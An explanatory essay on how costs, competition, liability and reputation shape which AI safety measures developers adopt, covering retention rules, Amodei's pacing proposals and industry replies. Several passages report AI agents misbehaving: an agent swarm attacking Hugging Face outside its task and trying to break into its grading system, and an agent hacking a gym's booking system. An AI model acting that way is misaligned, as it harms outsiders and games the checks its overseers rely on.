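# How market effects shape which AI safety measures are adopted, and whether safety standards can be set separately from them

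## What safety measures cost, and what it means to set standards separately

A safety measure is anything a developer of advanced AI models does to lower the risk that a model causes harm, such as testing it before release, filtering dangerous material out of its training data, monitoring how customers use it, protecting its files against theft or delaying its launch. A technical safety standard is a written specification of the measures, tests or results that a developer must meet, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. From July to December 2026, AI companies and governments disputed whether the developers of the most capable models should share common standards. The dispute is partly about engineering and partly about economics. The economic questions are how far costs, rivals, buyers, investors and courts influence which measures a developer adopts, and whether the people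 who write a standard can consider safety alone or must also weigh its effects on competition, access and investment.

Two developers may be able to build the same safeguard, yet only one adopts it. Data retention became an example in the summer of 2026. On 9 June Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 30 days. Consumer accounts already worked this way. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets out the new rule, which affected organisations with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the provider keeps no copy of prompts and answers. Anthropic's reason was that a skilled attacker can spread an operation over many sessions and accounts, so that no single exchange reveals it.

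OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, described the same danger. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy gave the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one. OpenAI did not impose retention on its business customers, but began testing a system that looks for such patterns across conversations. The system sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal, while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. A week earlier, Anthropic had written in a risk report that its retention rule posed real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

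On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems scan it, and alerts go to the customer's staff. Until the scheme was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with no data retention, which reopened the gap the June rule had closed for some months. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that by 23 November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

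The market may have weakened a safeguard here, or customers may have forced a better design that keeps the monitoring without the intrusion. We would need to know how many attacks each arrangement catches to tell which, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include those figures.

### The costs and who pays them

The most obvious cost of a safety measure is money, which goes to testers' salaries, outside auditors' fees, and data for safety training. The developer pays first and recovers what it can through prices, and its investors bear the rest. Sometimes the customer pays directly. Anthropic charges nothing for its new safeguards, but a customer that chooses to store the data pays its cloud provider for the storage and for every transfer, and must have its own employees review the alerts.

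The losses from delay are harder to estimate. A developer that holds a model back loses sales and perhaps customers who choose a competitor in the meantime, and people who would have used the model well have to wait. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had avoided the cost of retention, paused some of its work on training new models to deal with safety concerns. Anthropic, which had accepted that cost, did not pause, and Axios reported that it saw no current need to. A single measure is therefore not enough to rank developers as careful or careless.

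Testing and monitoring also use the same scarce chips that train new models and serve paying customers, so a developer short of chips has to give up some of that work to do them. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis expected the organisation to need substantial funding, mostly from industry, partly to pay for the computing power that large-scale testing requires.

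Some safety measures make the product less useful. When a user asks Fable 5 about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic's safeguards can block the request and pass it to a weaker model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5% of sessions. Most customers never notice it, but a biologist or a security engineer doing legitimate work may encounter it every day.

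A safety measure can lead a developer to lose customers. Many firms in regulated industries found models that required data retention hard to use, because a bank or law firm has to notify its clients and amend its contracts when it lets another company hold its data. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists the retention rule among the reasons it did not rise faster. Mowshowitz also lists unpopular models, a strong release from OpenAI and the season, so it is unknown how much the rule itself slowed growth.

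The link between a safety measure and lost business is much clearer in Anthropic's dispute with the US government. The company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic then warned prospective shareholders that other customers might also delay purchases or demand extra contract protections.

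### Why a developer's own interest falls short

All these costs eventually fall on someone who deals with the developer, but many of the benefits of safety go to other people. Economists call a harm or benefit an externality when it falls on people outside the transaction and so does not affect the firm's profit. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year. It lowers the developer's own expected losses from lawsuits, repairs and departing customers by $4 million, and everyone else's expected losses by $30 million. A developer that considers only profit would leave the safeguard out, because it would spend $10 million to save $4 million, even though society as a whole would save $34 million for the same $10 million.

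If a safety measure costs *c*, spares the developer a loss of *a* and spares outsiders a loss of *b*, the developer gains from it when *a* > *c*, and society gains when *a* + *b* > *c*. Developers therefore skip measures that cost more than *a* but less than *a* + *b*, even though society would gain from them.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, gives several reasons to expect *b* to be large in AI and *a* to be small. Many harms fall on third parties. If someone uses a model to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm but was never a customer of anyone involved. Harms may also be diffuse or slow to appear, and hard to trace to a particular design choice. Responsibility is shared among the model's developer, the company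 that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed it and the user. A court that made the developer pay would in effect move part of *b* into *a*, but Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can do this for AI. Competition adds to the problem, because a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

This argument from incentives doesn't measure how big the shortfall is, and it is consistent with developers taking some voluntary safety measures. Bengio and colleagues record that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though they find limited evidence on how well such measures work over time.

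Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public, illustrates the distinction. It devotes some 69,800 words to risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it treats harms as possible costs to Anthropic's shareholders and doesn't count the harm to everyone else, such as a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud. The objection is a little unfair to Anthropic, because a prospectus exists to inform investors, but it accurately describes what a firm's accounts include and what they leave out. The prospectus also warns, in a passage Nolan quotes, that a catastrophic incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry is able to cover. Beyond that point a developer could not compensate its victims even if a court ordered it to,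 so the excess would not reduce its profit either.

Safety spending can also benefit other firms, and this too can lead to underinvestment. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which an upstream provider supplies one general AI model to several competing downstream firms, which build products on it. The provider chooses its safety spending, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms add their own safety training and compete for buyers. A safer base model reduces accidents for each firm, but the provider recovers only part of the savings through its fees. It may therefore spend less on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit, let alone public welfare. The paper covers everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified advice, but leaves out catastrophic risk, where underinvestment matters most.

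### Market structure and the size of the firm

How much a given cost matters depends on market structure: how many firms compete, how similar their products are, how much the leader wins and who supplies whom. The retention rule was riskier for Anthropic than it would have been for a company without close rivals, because customers who disliked it could switch to OpenAI. The supply chain added to the risk, since many of the buyers were software companies that had promised their own clients confidentiality. Large buyers also had enough influence to get the rule changed. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on the replacement, including every American bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. A delay of a few months may also cost a company far more than the sales of those months if the leader takes most of the market.

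Firm size matters as well, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. Suppose a standard obliges every developer to run a yearly audit programme costing $20 million. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year and 40% for one that earns $50 million. (Twenty billion is no longer an extreme figure, since Anthropic took in most of that in a single quarter.) A per-use cost grows with sales instead. If the standard required a monitoring system that used one cent of computing power for every dollar of sales, the large company would pay $200 million and the small one $500,000, but each would spend 1% of its revenue.

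The two kinds of cost also change behaviour differently. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms produce less when a provider charges for every token, the unit of text a model processes, but a flat subscription does not change their output. A fixed compliance cost likewise does not change how much a firm sells once it is in the market, but it may determine whether the firm enters or stays. Revenue is a rough guide to who can pay, since a young company with small sales may hold billions from investors. A standard can also exempt small firms or scale the audit to the danger of the model.

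### Three meanings of "separate"

People who say safety standards should be separate from economics may mean any of three things, and their listeners can easily misunderstand which one they are arguing for.

A standard is separate in content when the people who set it choose the required level based on risk alone. For example, a rule might require a developer to be able to keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model, whatever the protection costs.

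A standard is separate in decision-making when one body sets the safety requirement and another deals with the economic effects. For example, a testing institute might set the pass mark while a competition authority monitors the effects on small developers.

A standard is separate in effect when it produces the same level of safety regardless of market conditions. A mandatory shutdown control would qualify if every developer installed it and it worked equally well whether the developer had one rival or ten.

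None of these kinds of separation entails the others. A government could give safety to one agency and competition to another, and still instruct the safety agency to require only what developers can reasonably afford. A separate agency would then set the standard, but its content would still depend on cost. Alternatively, a single ministry could handle both, set the standard by risk alone, and then subsidize the firms that struggle to meet it.

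Separateness in effect is the most demanding of the three, and Tsoy's results show why someone might reject it and keep the other two. Tsoy models a minimum level of safety for downstream firms. If the firms already exceed it because doing so is profitable, nothing changes. A higher minimum raises spending on safety but cuts profits, and a very strict one may lead firms to give up the AI model or, when the rule applies to the provider, drive the provider out of the market. The level of safety that firms would choose without a rule rises with the size of the market and falls with the cost of safety data. The same minimum can therefore have no effect in one market and be prohibitive in another, even with the perfect enforcement that Tsoy assumes. A regulator may accept these results and still believe that the minimum should be based on an assessment of risk.

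Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails, and wrote in September 2026 that "the dispute is over who writes them". That position is consistent with choosing a standard's level on risk alone. Gomez objects to how the decision is made, and rejects the idea that a standard is free of economic interests when the dominant developers draft it.

The retention case shows that a standard's wording also matters. A standard could say "keep all traffic for 30 days" or "be able to detect attacks that span many sessions", and regulators could derive either from risk alone. The first would have imposed on every bank the arrangement that Anthropic's customers resisted. The second would have allowed both OpenAI's system and Anthropic's replacement, provided that they work. Whether they work is a technical question, and it is a real concern for Anthropic's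 replacement because the alerts go to the customer. The customer is well placed to notice a thief using its credentials, but it can't be relied on to report its own misuse.

There are four main views on how competition and safety standards affect each other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called in September for a slower pace of AI development, holds that competition pushes developers to cut safety and that common rules are needed. OpenAI and Google, which are working with Anthropic on a standards body, tend to agree. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, holds that competition and liability already reward safety. Gomez, who according to The Straits Times accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel", holds that safety rules protect the companies that write them. The fourth view is that experts can set technical standards first and governments can handle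 the economic effects by other means. It draws most on economists in the tradition of Jan Tinbergen, who argued that a government needs a separate instrument for each of its goals.

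## The view that competition pushes developers to cut safety, so common rules are needed

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. They warned that AI's abilities might soon grow faster than people can understand or control, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means limiting how fast the most capable ("frontier") models improve so that safety work can keep up, but they did not ask their employers to stop. The policy researchers Fist and Khan later put the number of signers above 1,300 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic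 had backed the letter from their official accounts.

Dario Amodei came to the same position in stages. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, because it was unclear which stricter rules would help. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes, and proposed that independent testers examine the models and that the government be able to block a release. That plan set no limit on the speed of development, but he called for one in September.

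### Two reasons to slow down

The first reason Amodei (2026) gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei fears that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. Not everyone accepts the premise. In June, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted academics who saw useful tools and steady progress, but no cause for alarm. The evidence for Amodei's premise has grown since then. On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

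The second reason is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to break into the system that graded its performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can misbehave together, but his forecast also depends on how fast their abilities grow.

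The Hugging Face attack matters for common rules because the victim was another company. Even a developer that contains its own agents perfectly is exposed to its least careful rival's agents. Amodei reports similar but milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, and thinks every frontier developer should act as if the attack had been its own.

Amodei also explains why he did not want a slowdown in 2023, when others first called for one. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger systems. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

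### Three steps, and who can take them

Amodei's first step is to give outside evaluators, for example from the testing organisation METR, continuous access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. This arrangement is modelled on banking, where supervisors sometimes work among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and alone. It could act alone because having outside evaluators doesn't by itself delay a model or send customers elsewhere.

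In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. No company can do this alone, but rivals that agree to hold back their products may breach competition law. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support.

The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies. Only governments can negotiate such an agreement. The steps need not come in this order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others.

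### Why a good measure may need a rule

In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is most of the economic argument for common rules, since a company that delays alone could lose much of its lead.

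Suppose an AI developer is twelve weeks ahead of its closest rival and needs six weeks to protect its model files against theft. If it does this work alone, its lead shrinks to six weeks, and a second measure of the same length would eliminate the lead. If a rule requires both companies to do the work, each loses six weeks and the lead stays at twelve. The developer's files are equally safe in both cases, so the measure's technical merit cannot explain why the developer hesitates to adopt it alone but adopts it under a common rule.

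The cost *c* of a measure is its direct cost *d* plus the business *r* that the developer loses to rivals who don't adopt it. As before, *a* is the loss that the measure spares the developer. A developer acting alone gains only when *a* > *d* + *r*, but when every rival must adopt the measure too, *r* nearly disappears and the condition becomes *a* > *d*. Suppose a delay costs $50 million directly and $200 million in lost business, and spares the developer $80 million in expected losses. The developer ends up $170 million worse off if it delays alone, but $30 million better off if all its rivals delay too. A company can therefore sincerely ask the government to require a measure that it doesn't adopt on its own.

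A promise between the companies would not be enough. Once the others have delayed, each company could save the direct cost and win customers by quietly carrying on, and outsiders can't see what a company trains on its own computers. This is why Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. Some measures also cost a developer more than they save it, even when every rival adopts them. Developers would never choose these measures themselves, so a rule requiring them needs penalties.

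The argument also has a geographical limit, because a rule that binds only American companies leaves *r* in place wherever a foreign developer is close behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, which would allow a modest common delay but not one of several years.

### The November proposals

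*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law for frontier developers based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

Under the first principle, a company would assess the risks of a new frontier model whenever it began training the model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Earlier rules focused on commercial release, but Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that a model can go wrong or be stolen before any customer has used it. Under the second principle, government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block a training run or a release, following a defined procedure meant to prevent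 arbitrary or secret decisions. The third principle would require all frontier companies to admit the evaluators that Anthropic had accepted voluntarily.

The speed limit was harder to define, because developers have used AI for years to filter data or make chips run more efficiently, and Amodei does not object to that. He wants to prevent models from building their successors without human involvement or understanding. He would separate the two with a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of later ones. An agency could lengthen the period.

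Amodei considered two methods for the fifth principle. One was to cap the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. He now prefers the other, under which an agency would block the training or deployment of models that reach a certain level of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Parekh, Amodei prefers such thresholds because they reward a developer for making its models safer, while a cap only slows it down. Competition would then favour safety, since the first company to meet the requirement could move ahead first. But the agency would have to judge whether a safeguard is adequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers caps on computing power and doubts that the science of risk assessment can yet settle such judgements beyond dispute.

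Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions: federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and a company that complies with it should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei rejects the idea that liability alone could make AI safe.

Anthropic also reported steps it was already taking. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It moved the start of its next large training run from November to January to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model follows its developers' intentions and values), and may extend the delay. It stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026)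 adds that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 would follow. The company says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Anthropic will observe a 14-day waiting period on its own, but it would have the law require 60 to 90 days of everyone. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they count only the delay to AI's abilities, not whatever Anthropic's security and alignment teams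 achieve in the six weeks. Still, they suggest that a delay's commercial cost is a poor guide to how long it postpones those abilities.

### Who agreed, and to what

According to Parekh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all publicly supported the September essay within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips involved, opposed the idea, and Washington called it a hoax.

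The supporters did not all commit to the same thing. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing its development. The company had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his warning that AI with general human-level abilities could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He thus endorsed Amodei's diagnosis, but Gibson reports no promise from him to slow xAI down or admit evaluators.

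Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman published their own. They called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh points out that they named no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. These omissions are serious if competitive pressure is as strong as the July signers believed, because a company that respected the limit would still lose business to one that ignored it.

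A federal law is possible but not close. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects its prospects to improve once the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and would have to sign any bill.

### Could a worried company slow down alone?

Despite Amodei's concerns, Anthropic argues against slowing down alone. It says a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats this argument. The new leader might also be less careful. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices, an effect he calls a race to the top. But he says Anthropic would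 stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

This is a good reply to calls for a complete stop, but a weaker one to calls for a longer delay. Amodei concedes that a company can influence its rivals to some extent without leading, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first place. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September, though no law required it. When Anthropic announced its own delay, its shares rose about 7%. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially after a weekend of rumours about a code-breaking advance at the company, but investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster. Developers can delay somewhat without a common rule, but it is unclear for how long.

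Several critics think far more is needed than Anthropic has offered. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the only safe course is to stop the car. Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles but objects that they would gain too little time. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

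### A call from the company in front

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, accepts that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), he noted that the warning came from the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was very concerned, yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

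Amodei expected suspicion and wrote that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when this led others to accuse it of hype or regulatory capture, and has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The July statement is a better defence, since its signers included senior people at companies that would gain if Anthropic lost its lead. The argument about rivals' costs also holds no matter who makes it.

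Motive matters more for the details of a rule. In the two-company example, a common delay left the leader twelve weeks ahead, and Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company in second place could reasonably ask why a rule should preserve the leader's advantage.

Karpf also doubted that the evaluators would have much effect, because they are Anthropic's invited guests and, unlike bank supervisors, cannot rely on severe government penalties. The November principles address this by making access compulsory and letting the government block training. In October, however, the press had obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the pacing ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into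 policy language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would accept a compromise he now finds unacceptable. Amodei describes the November principles as an early outline, so the version Anthropic's lobbyists press for when the new Congress meets will be a better test of the company's motives.

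## The view that competition and liability already reward safety

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Mark Zuckerberg replied in a post on X. His company, Meta, had launched an AI agent called Muse earlier that month. Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that every laboratory has both the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, and can do so by itself. By contrast, the employees who signed the July statement had said that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Zuckerberg named no rival, but ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) describes the post as a rejection of the coordinated slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk supported.

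### Zuckerberg's four claims

Zuckerberg argues first that people won't want agents that are misaligned with them and don't do what they ask, so laboratories will have to make their models more aligned to attract customers. He expects trust and alignment to become the main differences between companies' agents, and laboratories that neglect them to fall behind. If he is right, it makes little sense to slow progress on AI's abilities until alignment catches up, because alignment is one of the abilities that customers pay for.

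The second claim is that laboratories face significant liability if their models cause harm, which gives them another strong reason to prevent it. Zuckerberg mentions here that Meta delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking its rivals to do the same.

Third, any laboratory can hire independent evaluators. Meta's AI laboratory already does so in several areas because it finds they improve the work, and Zuckerberg wants more evaluators, and more varied ones. He is closer to Amodei here than the tone of the dispute suggests, since Anthropic also admitted evaluators without waiting for anyone. They differ over what the evaluators may see. Amodei wants them embedded in the company, whereas a company that hires evaluators for particular areas chooses what they look at. A commercial motive explains why a company would pay outsiders to find faults before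 a launch better than it explains why the company would let them tell the public.

The fourth claim is that a developer can commit the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. Meta has made this commitment, and Zuckerberg says others can too. The commitment suits Meta's business because chips that serve users can earn money immediately. But it limits research only weakly, because it sets a share rather than an amount, and the post gives no percentage. A company with a million chips that uses 70% of them to serve users still has 300,000 for research, which may be more than a smaller rival owns.

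Zuckerberg closes by saying that a good future depends on the right balance of power. He had developed this idea in a long essay in August, in which he called control by a single entity AI's biggest risk, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Someone who holds that view will be wary of any agreement among a few leading companies on a common pace, even if the companies' safety concerns are sincere.

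### Huang's version

Jensen Huang of Nvidia took a similar position on the same day at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. "The market forces are already there, we don't need any new laws," he said, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*. In his view, companies should run as fast as they can but pause whenever they feel that a system is not in control. He also said companies need not choose between speed and safe products, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports his view that a company should time its releases so that it is confident the market will accept the product. This suggests that the market forces he means include customers' likely reaction, which would restrain a developer before anything had gone wrong.

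A week later the journalist Ezra Klein pressed Huang on the July statement. Dina (2026), in *Don't ship the product*, reports that Huang rejected its premise, saying that nobody pushes the laboratories to ship untested products. "These are companies with agency," he said (quoted at more length in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut*, 2026). A company that believes its product is unsafe can decide not to launch it.

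This is true, but the signers had not denied it. Their complaint was that a developer loses business by holding back. Huang can reply that a developer loses more by shipping a product before it is ready. Whether it does depends on how heavily customers and courts penalize a bad product.

Huang also found it strange that chief executives would ask for relief from antitrust or product liability law in order to pace themselves. Amodei did seek antitrust relief, according to Ingham, who reports that he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" so that companies could coordinate on safety standards. But relief from product liability does not fit the principles Amodei published in November, which would leave companies liable for careless harm.

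Huang supports outside auditors and says that governments should apply the many laws they already have. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI laboratories put 80% into making models more capable. He expects the laboratories to reverse that split and to use perhaps ten times as much computing power for evaluation. Nvidia would presumably sell many of the chips they would need. However, a chipmaker has unusually good commercial reasons to verify its work, because its customers discover the faults and it can't easily correct a chip after delivery. The comparison is most persuasive for the parts of AI safety where customers also discover the faults.

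Huang is also much less worried than Amodei. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Someone who accepts that figure needs the market to prevent only ordinary failures.

### When quality pays

The economic argument behind both positions is old. Buyers often cannot judge a product until after they pay for it, but they can then decide whether to buy again. A seller who depends on repeat purchases therefore risks losing future sales by delivering something bad. A company with a trusted brand has more to lose, because the brand lets it charge more and sell new products to people who have never tried them. It loses part of that advantage when the brand becomes associated with failures.

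Suppose a safety measure costs *c*. Without it, there is a probability *q* of a failure that customers notice and blame on the developer, who would then lose *V* in future profits as customers leave. The measure pays for itself through reputation alone when *qV* > *c*. If the measure costs $20 million and the lost profits would be $200 million, the developer should adopt it when *q* exceeds 10%. In the earlier notation, *qV* is part of *a*, the loss that a measure spares the developer itself.

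*V* may be large for personal agents. People give an agent access to their email, accounts and sometimes money, and someone whose agent has emptied their bank account is unlikely to renew the subscription. Zuckerberg's first claim is quite plausible for failures like this.

Competition rewards safety only if buyers can notice failures, blame the right company and switch to another product. A wrong flight booking is easy to notice, but a developer's poor security for its model files is hard to detect. Buyers may blame the wrong company because the agent and the model inside it can come from different firms. And an agent that has learned its user's habits over two years is harder to replace than a search engine, even if a rival offers something just as good.

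For reputation to encourage safety, the developer must care about later sales. A company that expects one winner to take most of the market soon may accept some damage to its reputation to become that winner. Reputation also corrects mistakes through repetition, as disappointed customers leave and the company improves. It therefore gives little protection against a failure so large that nobody gets a second try, unless the developer foresees the danger and has enough to lose.

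### Harm to the buyer and harm to everyone else

Even if all these conditions hold, buyers punish mainly the harms they suffer themselves. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500 Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes an Australian man who asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent hacked the gym's reservation system and cancelled other people's bookings. The man got what he had asked for. The people who lost their places had not chosen his agent, so they could not punish its developer by switching to a different one.

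According to Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, the August essay calls an agent aligned when it adopts the aims and values of its user instead of Meta's. The article raises the problem of a person who values harassment or wants to oppress others. Meta has rules against bullying and harassment on its platforms, but those rules limit what users can do, so they do not follow from giving users what they want. Zuckerberg may therefore be right that the market rewards alignment in Meta's sense, but the gym's other customers would be no better off.

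Still, the market does much better at preventing harm to third parties when the harm comes from an agent doing something that nobody, including its user, wanted. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to break into the system that graded their work, and no customer wants an agent that fakes its results. If the same training stops both behaviors, customers who pay for reliable agents unintentionally protect third parties too.

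Huang told Klein that the incident revealed two engineering problems. The market gives companies more reason to fix the first than the second. The first was alignment, which he described as telling software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits. Customers benefit directly from that. The second was containment, or isolating agents properly during tests. Customers gain little from a stronger test environment because they never use it. It mainly protects outsiders such as Hugging Face, which, as TechSpot notes, Nvidia now owns.

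In other cases the agent does what its user wants and someone else suffers. Customers may then penalize a company for adopting the safety measure. This happened with Anthropic's data retention rule, because banks and law firms had to accept an intrusion that mostly protected strangers. In his August essay, Zuckerberg promises users a fully private mode in which no service provider, including Meta, can see their information. Competition may well reward this because it benefits the buyer, but it would also make the kind of monitoring Anthropic wanted much harder, unless the checks run on the user's side.

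### The race to the top

Amodei believes in a weaker form of the same idea. In his September essay, he describes Anthropic's aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and "market-like forces" then induce its rivals to copy it. The term does not refer to building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

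Amodei describes recruitment in more detail than the other forces. In his November essay he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each one who accepts to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and a safety technique can spread simply because a company publishes it. He compares these forces to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate them because nobody directs them.

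Competition for engineers can reward safety even where buyers don't. A bank may not care whether its model could help someone attack a stranger, but an engineer deciding where to work may care a great deal. That gives the developer a financial reason to protect people who aren't its customers. Staff can also leave. Ingham reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The warning added to public alarm and, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, built momentum for regulation.

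Amodei's account is first-hand, but he has an interest in it and does not name the practices that spread. Measures are also more likely to spread this way if outsiders can see them and rivals can copy them cheaply. A company can start publishing longer safety reports if that helps it hire, but it will hesitate to copy a delay of several months that costs more than the extra recruits are worth.

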